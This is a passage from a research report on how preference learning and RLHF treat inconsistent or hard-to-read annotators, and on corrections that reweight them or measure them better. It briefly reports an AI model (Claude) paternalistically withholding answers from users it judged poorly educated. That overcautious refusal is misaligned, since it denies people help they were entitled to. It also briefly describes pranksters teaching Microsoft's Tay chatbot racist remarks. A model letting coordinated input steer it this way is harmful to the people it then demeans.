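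*Public Reason that Speaks to People* (Chambers, 2007) explains Iris Marion Young's distinction between two ways of leaving people out. *External exclusion* keeps people out of the discussion, while *internal exclusion* lets them in but gives their words less weight because they don't speak in the expected way. A developer can reduce external exclusion by recruiting a broader panel. But annotators who are included still have little influence if each of their judgments adds only a quarter of a vote.

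Young also argued that passion, metaphor and storytelling can help people understand one another, so dismissing them loses information. This gives defenders of equal concern a reason to object too. The comparison with AI systems works best for dialects and second languages, where the person has spoken clearly and the system has failed to understand. It is weaker for people who waver, because their random clicks aren't a way of expressing themselves.

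An equal say is also hard to define. Giving more weight to someone's random clicks adds noise to the decision but gives that person no more control. An equal say also doesn't guarantee equal benefit. The cooking website counted Carla's preference fully and still chose short answers. A more plausible demand is that everyone should have an equal opportunity to make their preferences understood.

Counting every judgment equally can be unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of annotators who judge whether text is harmful. If most of them don't recognize certain kinds of discrimination, they will outvote the few who do, and the system will harm people those few could have protected.

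### Epistemic injustice

In *Testimonial Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (2007) describes the wrong a speaker suffers when prejudice makes a listener believe them less than the evidence warrants. This *testimonial injustice* is a different wrong from receiving too small a share. In Fricker's main example, from *To Kill a Mockingbird*, an all-white jury convicts Tom Robinson, a Black man accused of rape, although the attacker led with his left fist and Robinson's left arm is disabled. Fricker notes that in everyday life, a speaker's accent can more subtly affect how much people believe them.

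Parts of this account support equal concern. Fricker holds that listeners should match their trust to the evidence, so a learner that correctly discounts a noisy signal commits no testimonial injustice. Honest mistakes don't count either, because they involve no prejudice. Fricker imagines an ethicist who looks a stranger up online, wrongly concludes that he is a medic, and takes his views on ethics less seriously. Fricker would not call this testimonial injustice, even if the search was careless.

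By this standard, speech recognition software that drops the "no" from Ana's "no chemistry" has only made an error. A digital twin that relies on a demographic stereotype even though it has 500 of the person's own answers comes closer to an injustice. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) applies the term more broadly, to language models that systematically mistranslate or downrank what people say in less dominant languages. Fricker's definition would cover this only if prejudice contributed, for example to a developer's decision about which languages were worth testing.

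Fricker also denies that credibility is a good to be shared fairly, partly because it isn't scarce. Believing one speaker doesn't usually require doubting another. But influence over a single shared decision is scarce, since more for one person means less for someone else. So even if a learner gives each person exactly as much credibility as the evidence warrants, we still need to ask whether influence is shared fairly.

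Fricker's other category, *hermeneutical injustice*, concerns missing concepts. *Beyond Distributive Justice* (2026), a paper on targeted advertising, defines it as wrongful gaps in the shared resources people use to make sense of their experiences. Advertising can contribute to these gaps by never showing some audiences a relevant idea, or by repeatedly showing them a distorted version. A value learner can create a similar gap by offering no option that fits what a person wants, as when the grieving user saw only secular replies.

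### What annotators are for

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right way to choose annotators, and to check and combine their judgments, depends on why those judgments count. Under the *extension* model, annotators apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. Under the *evidence* model, they provide evidence about either a fact or what a community thinks. Under the *authority* model, they act as a small legislature for the population, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

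The last column of this table applies Coyne's distinctions to a person whose judgments are inconsistent or hard to interpret:

| Model | Reason a judgment counts | What follows for a hard-to-read annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | It matches what the designers would say | The designers may overrule or replace them |
| Evidence about a fact | It helps show what is true | Less weight, unless they know something others don't |
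| Evidence about a community | It helps show what people think | They stay in the sample, because dropping them could bias it |
| Authority | It comes from a member of a representative body | The same vote as everyone else |

Coyne finds all three models in practice. OpenAI's InstructGPT researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, so it made sense to hire contractors who agreed with them. Anthropic's 2022 project is closer to the evidence model because it mostly let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne's example of authority is *jury learning*, a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups should decide a question and in what proportions.

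The distinction helps explain when quality filters are fair. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a sensible check for extension and facts, but not for community views or authority, where disagreement is expected. The filter that gave three fans of long answers zero weight was suitable for the factual questions but not for those about length.

Coyne argues that annotators have authority only if they are a random or representative sample, and that the designers probably also have to agree to be bound by them. A contractor hired through a freelancing site therefore has no special claim to influence as an annotator, though they may still have claims as a stakeholder. A company can also mislead people by presenting its own choices as the public's, which Coyne warns makes the company appear less responsible for any harm.

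Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions. Judging whether a chatbot gave the right dose of a medicine calls for evidence about facts, and judging whether a word is offensive calls for evidence about community standards. Deciding whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy calls for authority. A company may largely decide matters of style for itself, so the cooking website could choose short answers without giving every visitor an equal say. Someone still has to weigh these qualities against one another, and Coyne suggests asking which model should govern that decision too.

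Unclear instructions can make people's preferences hard to read. OpenAI asked its contractors to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether they should follow company policy, public opinion or their own judgment. Coyne suspects that such instructions partly explain why annotators often disagree. An annotator who switched between these standards would look inconsistent even if they answered carefully every time.

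### Doubts about preferences as the target

Equal concern and an equal say both give a learner reason to find out what people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are evidence of people's values and should not be the target. People form preferences from their reasons and values, and the preferences they report depend on what they are asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, although some of them would think it wrong to build one.

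Preferences can also adapt to bad circumstances. Sen and Williams note that a person living under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to want freedom. A system that read this person's preferences perfectly would help keep them in the same position.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead follow the standards of a good assistant. It would admit uncertainty about what a person values and avoid assuming that preferences in one situation apply in another. It would also recognize that some options are hard to compare, and help the person make an informed choice without saying which option is best. Difficulty comparing options could also explain inconsistent answers. Someone who chooses a job in one city on Monday and a job in another on Tuesday may see good reasons for both. The Bradley-Terry model can represent that inconsistency only as a small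 difference in value or a low β.

For systems that affect many people, the paper favors standards that stakeholders negotiate, ideally ones that nobody could reasonably reject. In the copyright example, authors might get a veto even if most users wanted the stories.

Articulate people still have an advantage under this approach. Sanders's criticism also applies to negotiation, where people who argue in the expected way do better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for standards that people *would* accept if negotiation is impractical, but somebody then has to work out what a hard-to-read person would accept. An assistant that looks past stated preferences may also become paternalistic. Claude was arguably paternalistic when it withheld answers from users it took to be poorly educated.

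### Two patients with the same record

In a hypothetical case, a hospital's AI assistant asks patients whether they would prefer strong pain relief that makes them drowsy or weaker relief that leaves them alert. It asks Elena and Felix four times each, and both choose each option twice. Elena firmly wants to be alert when her children visit, but the assistant's poor translation sometimes reverses the options. Felix understands the question and doesn't mind either way. Their records are identical because inconsistent answers and weak preferences can produce the same data. The assistant uses the answers to advise on each patient's treatment and to set a default for the whole ward.

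Equal concern allows the assistant to give both records little weight, but it also requires the hospital to consider what it might be missing. Suppose patients like Elena lose 10 units of welfare if they get the wrong treatment, and the default is wrong for half of them. Calling an interpreter takes 1 unit of welfare from other patients. If half of all records like these come from bad translation, each call saves 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 units on average, so the hospital should call. If only a tenth do, each call saves 0.5 units on average, which is less than other patients lose, so the hospital shouldn't call. The gain equals the loss when a fifth of the records come from bad translation.

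Defenders of an equal say would want the interpreter even at one in ten, because Elena lacked the opportunity Felix had to be understood. Whether she has suffered testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense depends on the hospital's reasons. She would have if the staff had ignored warnings because they assumed that patients from her country were always vague, but not if the hospital had honestly misjudged the software, or even bought it carelessly.

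In Coyne's terms, the answers are evidence about a community when the hospital uses them to set the ward's default. If the software garbles the answers of everyone who speaks Elena's language, the default will tend to neglect what those patients want. Neither patient's preference can settle which dose is safe, because that is a factual question. Elena has a say over her own treatment because it is hers. She isn't judging on behalf of designers or representing a population, so none of the three models fits her case well.

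An assistant of the kind Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe would ask both patients what matters to them during the day. Elena could then mention her children's visits, if the translation was good enough. Felix might be content, or he might say he doesn't mind because, after months in hospital, he no longer expects anyone to ask. In that case, the assistant would need to find out more even though it had read his indifference correctly.

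All four approaches would support getting Elena an interpreter if the hospital knew that translation was the problem and could fix it cheaply. The hospital might only need to know her first language, which would distinguish her record from Felix's and raise the chance of a translation error well above one in five. All four would also accept Felix's lack of influence if he had understood the question, had a fair chance to answer and was not merely resigned. Even if his answers counted as full votes on the default, they would cancel out, with two on each side.

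People would still disagree about a patient who cares a great deal but whose answers stay inconsistent after the hospital has done everything it reasonably can. Everyone could accept the hospital's best guess for her own treatment. But in setting the ward's default, a utilitarian would accept a smaller expected benefit for her if the other patients gained more in total, while a defender of equal benefit would give up some of that total to help her.

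## Corrections that change how people are weighted

A hospital that changes its patients' weights to serve them all equally would give up some total benefit. The amount depends on how much better it can read some patients' preferences than others' and on how it changes the weights.

### Equal weights

The simplest correction is to stop discounting noisy signals. In the earlier model of one decision for 100 people, the learner would add up everyone's raw signals without first multiplying each one by its reliability, r. Everyone's true gain would then have the same covariance with the sum, so everyone would have the same expected benefit, τ / √(2π·Σ(1/r)).

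The table, calculated for this report, shows how benefits change compared with weighting by reliability. In each row, half the people are easier to read than the other half.

| Reliability of the two halves | Easier-to-read half | Harder-to-read half | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | −13% | +15% | −1.0% |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | −29% | +41% | −5.7% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | −67% | +200% | −40% |

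Equality lowers the total benefit only slightly when the halves differ moderately in reliability. It lowers the total much more when one half's signals are nearly worthless, because their noise then decides many of the outcomes. A compromise is to multiply each signal by the square root of its reliability. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, this gives the harder-to-read half 22% more benefit and lowers the total by 1.4%, which is about half the gain and a quarter of the loss under full equality.

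With equal weights, the learner also doesn't need to estimate anyone's reliability, so it cannot mistake dissent for error as quality filters do.

However, the calculation assumes that signals measure the strength of a preference, plus random noise, whereas a click shows only which option someone chose. A developer can stop prolific annotators from dominating by giving each person the same total weight, but a hesitant person's clicks will still cancel one another out. To correct for that, the learner has to infer the preferences behind the clicks.

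### Dividing out consistency

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm of a person's odds of choosing X over Y is β·d, so if β is known, a learner can divide by it to recover d. In the earlier 60/40 example, everyone preferred their option by 1 unit, but β was 0.5 for X's supporters and 2 for Y's. Their log-odds of choosing their preferred option are therefore 0.5 and 2. Dividing by β gives 1 unit for each group, so X correctly comes out ahead by 0.2 units on average, whereas the pooled estimate favored Y.

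The same division does harm if everyone is equally consistent and X's supporters care less. It doubles their 0.5-unit preference for X and halves the other group's 2-unit preference for Y. The result is X, although Y is better by 0.5 units on average.

Dividing by a small number also magnifies noise. Suppose three people each prefer X to Y by 1 unit and compare the two 100 times. The learner's estimate of that preference is typically off by 0.15 units for someone with β = 2, 0.41 for β = 0.5, and 2.0 for β = 0.1, which is twice the size of the preference. A learner that accounts for this noise will shrink the noisier estimates toward the average, which removes some of the influence that the division restored.

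The learner also has to estimate each person's β. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) estimate it together with the values of the options, without test questions. Their method uses its current estimate of the values to judge how closely each worker follows them, uses those judgments to improve the estimate, and repeats. Since the choices reveal only the product of β and d, the method fixes the overall scale of the values by convention. The researchers report that it did better than earlier methods, especially when there were many spammers.

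But the method assumes that all workers share the same values. Like the Dawid-Skene method, it therefore gives hesitant workers *less* weight and can count a consistent dissenter's choices in reverse. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) discusses a related ambiguity in such models. A model predicts exactly the same choices if all the values and the sign of every worker's β are reversed, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which side is answering backwards.

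Giving groups their own values avoids this assumption but brings back the original ambiguity. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) describes a reward model that learns separate scores for groups with different values. It also learns a *temperature* for each group, which is the inverse of the group's consistency. A high temperature doesn't prove that the group's members make more mistakes.

A single β per person is also too simple. Liu and colleagues describe newer methods that let β vary with the type of question or predict it from an annotator's background. The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms supports varying β by question type more than predicting it from background.

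### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) was an early attempt to protect groups whose preferences a single reward model fails to reflect. It trains a separate reward model for each group, then adjusts the chatbot to raise the average score of whichever group is currently worst off. Unlike the robust training proposed for recommenders, it requires each annotator's group to be known or inferred by clustering annotators' judgments. The paper reports that win rates rose by more than 16% on average and by more than 33% for minority groups, without worse results for the majority.

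It is expensive, however. *MPO* (2025) notes that the method requires several reward models and that balancing competing goals can make training unstable.

A more serious problem arises when the worst-off group is also small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, point out that the error in a group's reward model shrinks only with the square root of the number of judgments the group supplies. A group that supplies 1% of the data therefore has errors about ten times as large as if it had supplied all of it. MaxMin training then optimizes the chatbot for the least accurate reward model. When Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments with smaller minorities, the minority had to supply about 20% of the data before it did roughly as well as the majority.

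Their alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, learns a small set of traits from everybody's judgments and uses each group's own judgments only to decide how much that group values each trait. They compared the two methods on simulated groups. In a film review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority mainly wanted positive ones but also valued brevity. In a mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step explanations. The figures are the minority's average scores:

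| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the groups' true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

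Sharing traits helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, perhaps because the group then had enough judgments to train its own reward model. SharedRep also relies on the groups having traits in common. Both groups wanted short reviews, so the majority's judgments helped the system learn about the minority. A minority that wanted something nobody else cared about would gain little, like the fan of silent comedies whose tastes are missing from a recommender's shared dimensions.

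Worst-group training has another problem that more data cannot fix. To identify the worst-off group, the learner has to compare how satisfied different groups are, but pairwise choices reveal only the differences between one group's own scores. Suppose the learned gap between X and Y is 0.5 for X's supporters and 2 for Y's supporters, and the developer ignores the usual penalty for straying from the starting point. The best mix for the worst-off group depends on where the developer sets zero on each group's scale:

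| What each group scores as zero | How often the chatbot should produce X |
|---|---|
| Its less preferred option | 80% |
| The midpoint between the options | 50% |
| Its favorite option | 20% |

All three scales fit the clicks equally well. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) proved in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum, such as the average, is the only way to combine groups' scores without this problem. A developer who wants to help the worst-off group therefore needs other evidence of how satisfied people are, such as ratings of their overall experience.

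### Equal accuracy across groups

A developer could instead require the reward model to predict every group's choices equally well. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into training. In the simplest version, the developer calculates the average probability that the reward model gives to the answers each group chose. Training then improves the model's predictions as usual, but adds a penalty that keeps growing while the gap between groups exceeds a set limit. Another version compares groups only among people who share a relevant trait, such as age for an educational chatbot.

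The constraint limits the gap between groups but not how the model closes it. If the model gives 70% probability to men's choices and 60% to women's, it can meet the constraint by predicting women's choices better or men's worse. A model that gave 50% to every choice would meet it perfectly. The usual training goal discourages such useless predictions, but when groups differ in consistency, the model may have to predict some people's choices less well to meet the constraint.

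Suppose members of one group pick their preferred answer 62% of the time and members of another do so 88% of the time. A model that knew these figures exactly would assign an average probability of 53% to the first group's choices and 79% to the second's. Even if it assigned 100% probability to the first group's preferred answer, its average for that group would be only 62%. It could close the gap only by making worse predictions for the second group, which would not help the first group.

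Disagreement causes a similar difficulty. Suppose one group always picks X and another always picks Y. A model with a single score for each answer can predict both groups equally well on that question only by giving X and Y the same score. Since the constraint applies to the average over all comparisons, the model could also meet it by scoring one group's choices higher on some questions and the other group's higher on the rest.

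Choi and colleagues first tested the method by predicting employment from American census data. The simplest version of the constraint reduced the gap between groups from 3.7 percentage points to 0.7, while overall accuracy stayed at 88–89%.

They then trained reward models on PRISM, using three small language models, and tested them on BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social stereotypes. Some questions don't contain enough information to answer, so choosing a particular person suggests bias. With the simplest constraint, the bias score on these questions fell from 14.7 to 6.8 for Gemma 2, from 11.9 to 9.2 for Phi-3 and from 11.4 to 9.1 for Qwen 2.5. Accuracy on them fell by less than a point for Gemma and rose for the other two.

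These results show that the method can reduce stereotyping with little downside. They are weak evidence that it helps people who are hard to read, because BBQ tests what a model assumes about people mentioned in a question, not how well it learns people's preferences. The main PRISM results also show only how much the gaps between groups narrowed, not whether the model got better at reading the group it read worst.

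### A reward model for each person

If a developer records who made each judgment, the learner can estimate each person's preferences separately and combine them explicitly. Shirali and colleagues show that recording only which pairs of judgments came from the same person is enough to improve on standard training, because the pairs reveal how much people differ.

They also found a way to recover the average preference without modeling individuals, if someone from every group judges every pair. The developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben prefer short answers by 1 unit and Carla prefers long ones by 1.5. If all three have β = 1, they will all pick the short answer 9.7% of the time and all pick the long one 5.9% of the time. The ratio is 1.65, or exp(0.5), and 0.5 is their net preference for short answers (1 + 1 − 1.5).

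In a test with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length responses, this method raised reward models' agreement with the true average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, it discards 84% of the data in the example with Ana, Ben and Carla. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any method of this type that is guaranteed to find the right answer must also ignore every comparison on which the groups disagree. This method also doesn't correct for inconsistency. If people's β differs, the ratio reflects the total of β·d, so hesitant people still count for less.

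*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes using personalized reward models as a jury. The chatbot writes several responses, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Rankings discard how far apart the scores are, so the vote of a juror with weak or inconsistent preferences counts as much as anyone else's. Developers can inspect the votes and change who is on the jury. The paper demonstrates the idea with simulated annotators from different centuries.

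In the 60/40 example, X would win such a vote by 60 to 40 if every juror's model were right. But suppose the learner has seen each person compare X with Y only ten times and assigns each vote to the option that person picked more often. It would then count about 22% of X's hesitant supporters as voting for Y, and Y would win with 53%. With 25 comparisons each, X would win with 54%. An equal vote therefore helps hesitant people only if the learner has enough data to cast their votes correctly. Like dividing out β, it also gives people who barely care the same say as people who care a great deal.

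Separate models also take more training and storage, and the results from Eldagla and colleagues suggest that the gain may be small.

### Privacy and crude labels

Equal weighting of raw signals needs no personal records, but most other corrections require developers to link judgments to individuals or groups. A record of someone's answers about religion, health or politics can be sensitive even without a name. Choi and colleagues suggest that a classifier or language model could infer missing demographic details. Developers could then apply the constraint without asking people about themselves, but the inferences could introduce the stereotypes that make digital twins inaccurate.

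Broad labels can also direct help to the wrong people. Inconsistency was almost unrelated to demographics in PRISM and PluriHarms, so a correction based on gender or ethnicity would miss most inconsistent respondents. Such a correction could do more for speakers of a dialect that the system misreads, if the label identified them. But a label such as "African American" includes many people who rarely or never use African American Language.

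Narrower groups fit people better but leave less data for each. Five characteristics with four categories each produce 1,024 combinations, but PRISM has only 1,500 participants. Choi and colleagues' fairness guarantee weakens as the smallest group shrinks, so it is least informative for the people narrow labels are supposed to protect.

### When misstating a preference pays

Corrections also change what people can gain by misleading the learner. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people act, infers what each wants, and then tries to maximize their total welfare. A person who cares only about their own welfare may do better by acting as if they had different preferences.

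Suppose an assistant learns how long its answers should be by averaging sample answers from three people. Ana wants 100 words, and the others write samples of 120 and 150. If Ana writes 100 words, the assistant settles on about 123. If she writes 30, it settles on exactly 100. Her best sample length is the number of people times the length she wants, minus the total length of the others' samples. She has to know or guess how long those samples will be, and she cannot write fewer than zero words.

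People don't always gain by exaggerating their preferences. In one of the paper's simulations, two people showed a robot how to move around a small grid. The second person liked two kinds of square. That person did best by acting honestly when the first person liked one of the same kinds, but did better by misleading the robot when the first person liked only a third kind, which the second didn't care about.

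No weighting rule can remove this problem completely. The paper applies a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, which shows that a rule that never rewards people for misstating their preferences must either limit the outcome to two options or let one person choose among the available options. If such a rule involves chance, it can only mix these two types.

The theorem assumes that people can act dishonestly without any direct consequences for themselves. In a follow-up paper, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) consider people whose demonstrations also affect them directly. Ana, for example, would be less willing to write 30-word samples if she also had to use them. The researchers analyzed a vote in which three people choose among three options and the most popular option wins. When voting had no direct consequences for the voter, a third of possible preferences gave someone a reason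 to vote dishonestly. The share fell to a ninth when voters also received the option they voted for and it counted as much to them as the collective result.

Each correction creates its own incentives. The following table is based on how the rules work, since these papers don't show how often real annotators try to manipulate them:

| Correction | Misstatement that could pay |
|---|---|
| Equal weights on stated strength | Claiming to care more than one does |
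| Dividing out β | Answering carelessly on unimportant questions and firmly on important ones |
| Worst-group training | Appearing badly served |
| A vote among personalized models | None with two options; with three or more, ranking a strong rival too low |

The approach in the second row could be quite effective. If someone's careless answers lead the learner to estimate β = 0.5, it will infer a preference of 4 units from a firm preference with β·d = 2, so the person would gain influence by appearing inconsistent.

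Wojtowicz and colleagues showed that standard pooling already rewards exaggeration, so the problem exists even without these corrections. A single annotator among thousands has little effect, and a hired annotator may never use the system. Coordinated users have more to gain from exaggerating. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016. In less than 24 hours, a group of pranksters taught it to make racist comments by sending it many extreme messages.

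Limiting each person's influence makes such attacks less effective, but it also limits the influence of people who really do have strong preferences, such as the students who cannot afford college without a Pell Grant.

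## Corrections that measure people better

Reweighting redistributes influence among people using the information a system already has about them. Better measurement adds information, so people whose preferences the system infers poorly can gain without reducing the total benefit.

### What better measurement gains and costs

In the earlier model of one decision for 100 people, half had a reliability of 0.8 and half had 0.4. Equal weighting lowered the total benefit, but collecting more information can raise it. The table shows two ways of doing so. Its figures are this report's own calculations of the change from weighting each person's single signal by its reliability.

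| Change | Easier-to-read half | Harder-to-read half | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signals from each harder-to-read person (r rises from 0.4 to 0.8) | −13% | +73% | +15% |
| Six signals from each easier-to-read person (r rises from 0.8 to 0.96) | +13% | −6% | +6% |

In the first row, the easier-to-read half lose 13% because they now share influence with people whose signals are just as informative, although the learner still reads them as accurately as before. Spending the same effort on the easier-to-read half instead raises the total by less than half as much and widens the gap.

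The cost in people's time can be high. Suppose the learner knows everyone's β, and each person prefers one option by 1 unit. After n comparisons, the variance of its estimate of that preference is about

1 / (n·β²·p·(1 − p))

where p is the chance that the person picks the option they prefer. By this report's calculation, someone with β = 0.5 has to answer about 715 comparisons to give the same precision as 100 from someone with β = 2. Someone with β = 0.1 would need nearly 17,000. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared judgments of written and spoken replies, people spent an average of 79 seconds on each written comparison. At that pace, the person with β = 2 would finish in a little over two hours and the person with β = 0.5 in nearly sixteen. The people who find answering hardest would have to do the most of it.

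The sevenfold difference applies to a preference of 1 unit. If both people preferred an option by 3 units, the consistent person would need almost four times as many comparisons as the other, because that person would hardly ever make the slips that reveal how strong a preference is.

### Asking the same person again

Asking each person the same question twice can separate wavering from disagreement. People who waver as Ana does repeat their first answer only about 61% of the time, while people with firm opinions always do.

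Repeating a question doesn't separate a weak preference from careless answering, because it reveals only the product β·d. In an example from *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), a user picks chatbot A over chatbot B 60% of the time. The user may be fully attentive, with A giving the better answer 60% of the time. Or A's answer could always be better, with the user paying attention a fifth of the time and otherwise picking at random.

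Cai and Li point out that a public chatbot can't require its users to judge the same answers again. They suggest showing users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and filtering out anyone who doesn't pick the stronger model's answers often enough. This works if everyone agrees on which model is better. A user who prefers the weaker model's style would look inattentive even if they chose carefully.

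Repeated answers solve a different problem when everyone has the same known β. Suppose β = 1, 70% of people prefer X by 1 unit and 30% prefer Y by 3 units. Y is better by 0.2 units on average, but X wins 53% of the comparisons. To find the average, the learner needs each person's log-odds of picking X, which equal an endless sum:

log(p/(1 − p)) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²]/2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³]/3 + …

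Here p is the person's chance of picking X, p² is the chance of picking it twice in a row, and so on. With one answer per person, a learner can estimate only the first term, which gives the ordinary vote margin. Each further answer lets it estimate one more term. In this example, a learner that adds up the terms still favors X with seven answers per person, but correctly favors Y with eight.

Aiyer and Shao prove that the number of repeats needed grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest difference in average value that the learner has to detect, and that no method can do better in the worst case. A more obvious method, which estimates each person's preference, limits it to the possible range and averages the results, can need at least 1/Δ² repeats, up to a constant factor, because the limits bias estimates of strong preferences downward. They also describe a method that randomly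 decides how many answers to use from each person. In one simulation, it used an average of between 1 and 2.24 answers per person, although a few people had to answer many more times.

These results assume that each answer is independent of the person's earlier ones. Someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it adds no new information, so a developer has to wait before asking again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot replies again after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one reply "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments, which made the test cleaner but left out people's weak preferences.

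Asking annotators the same question repeatedly won't reveal every misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues describe one annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a consistency check, although they are answering different questions. A developer would have to ask them how they understand the word.

### Choosing whom to ask next

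*Active learning* saves effort by choosing each question for what the answer is likely to reveal. The simplest version, *uncertainty sampling*, asks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a more careful rule, which chooses the question with the largest

uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the person's preferences were known

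The second part is the noise in the person's own choices, which learning can't remove. The table applies the rule to three people. For each of the first two, the learner assigns equal odds to a preference for X or Y, with the size of the preference known to be 1 unit. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin flip has 1 bit.

| Person | Uncertainty about the answer | Would remain | Expected gain |
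|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Known to be indifferent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling treats all three alike, so it could keep asking Felix about pain relief indefinitely. *Beyond Labels* (2026) gives the example of asking people to label a neutral word such as "table", where most of the uncertainty comes from the people rather than from gaps in the learner's knowledge. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) adds that people tend to make more mistakes on the items a model is least sure about.

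The more careful rule avoids this waste, but it gives a question to the consistent person about eleven times the score of the same question to the hesitant one. A learner that uses this rule to divide questions among a whole population will mostly leave hesitant people waiting until it has little left to learn from everyone else.

Active learning is more useful for people whom the learner misreads because it has seen few others like them. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves this for a simple classification problem in which a pattern that holds for the majority fails for a minority. The model is less certain about minority cases, so uncertainty sampling picks them more often. Someone who expresses unusual tastes clearly is in a similar position to that minority, unlike someone with common tastes who answers erratically.

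Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, tested how different rules affect the people a system serves worst. They used simulated people with known preferences. An AI model first guessed every preference, and each rule could then replace 20% of the guesses with true answers. These scores are averages over four collections of simulated people, and 100 would mean that every label was right:

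| How the questions were chosen | Everyone | Worst-served 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 81.6 | 77.5 |
| At random | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| Uncertainty sampling | 86.5 | 82.2 |
| Ding and colleagues' method | 90.1 | 87.4 |

Uncertainty sampling was better than random choice on average but made almost no difference to the worst-served group. The researchers' own method estimates how wrong each guess is by comparing it with the guesses of three other AI models. It can also give extra priority to people whose preferences it represents badly, but this raised the worst-served group's score by less than 0.3 points. Most of the improvement came from estimating the errors better.

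This method can't detect a stereotype about someone if all the AI models share it. Their guesses will agree, so the estimated error will be small and the learner won't ask that person anything.

Ding and colleagues also tried doubling the weight on a randomly chosen tenth of the population. That group's score rose by 9 to 10 points, but the group took over a third of the questions, and scores fell on average and for the worst-served people. Favoring a chosen group can leave less help for people outside it whose preferences are read poorly. The choice of priorities mattered much less once the researchers had trained a model on the labels, changing no score by more than 0.13 points in the two collections they checked.

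A developer can also make each question easier to answer. A person teaching a robot can attend to only a few aspects of a task at once, so the robot in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) asks about the aspects that the person taught least clearly and explains what to look at when answering. In a user study, the targeted questions and the explanations each improved what the robot learned, and they worked better together.

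### Other ways of asking

Park and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a different format can narrow gaps between groups. Their simulations had smaller gaps by education, income and politics when they drew on interviews and surveys as well as demographics. Other recent tests mostly measure whether people take part, which is only the first step toward understanding them.

*Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) compared six ways of asking 315 women in rural India ten questions about subjects such as money, menstruation and contraception. None of the women had an undergraduate degree, and 38% had no formal schooling.

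| Format | Average share of questions answered |
|---|---|
| Paper, with a volunteer reading aloud | 46% |
| Web form | 51% |
| Voice, on a web page | 68% |
| Voice, by phone | 74% |
| Phone, with a respectful conversational AI | 83% |
| The same, with local dialect and listening cues such as "hmm" | 89% |

Literacy can't explain all of this, because the women in the paper group didn't have to read. Some may have found it easier to discuss contraception with a machine than with a local volunteer. Maurya did not assign the formats at random or check whether the extra answers were accurate. The women also didn't know they were talking to an AI, which might have changed what they were willing to tell it.

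Speaking isn't easier than typing for everyone. Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, had an AI interview people in Germany about migration by voice or by text chat. Speakers produced about twice as many words as typists, but only 56% of them reported no trouble giving answers, compared with 79% of typists. Dropout was concentrated among people who had to use voice, and most of those who could choose picked chat. A participant in *Deaf and Hard of Hearing Access to Intelligent Personal Assistants* (2026) found that the software did not recognize "my deaf voice". Students in *Say What?* (2026), some of whom were not native English speakers, complained that voice input garbled their programming instructions. Listening also takes time. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, people took 136 seconds per comparison to judge spoken replies, though they found it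 no harder than reading. Letting people choose the format, and use their first language, is therefore safer than replacing one compulsory format with another.

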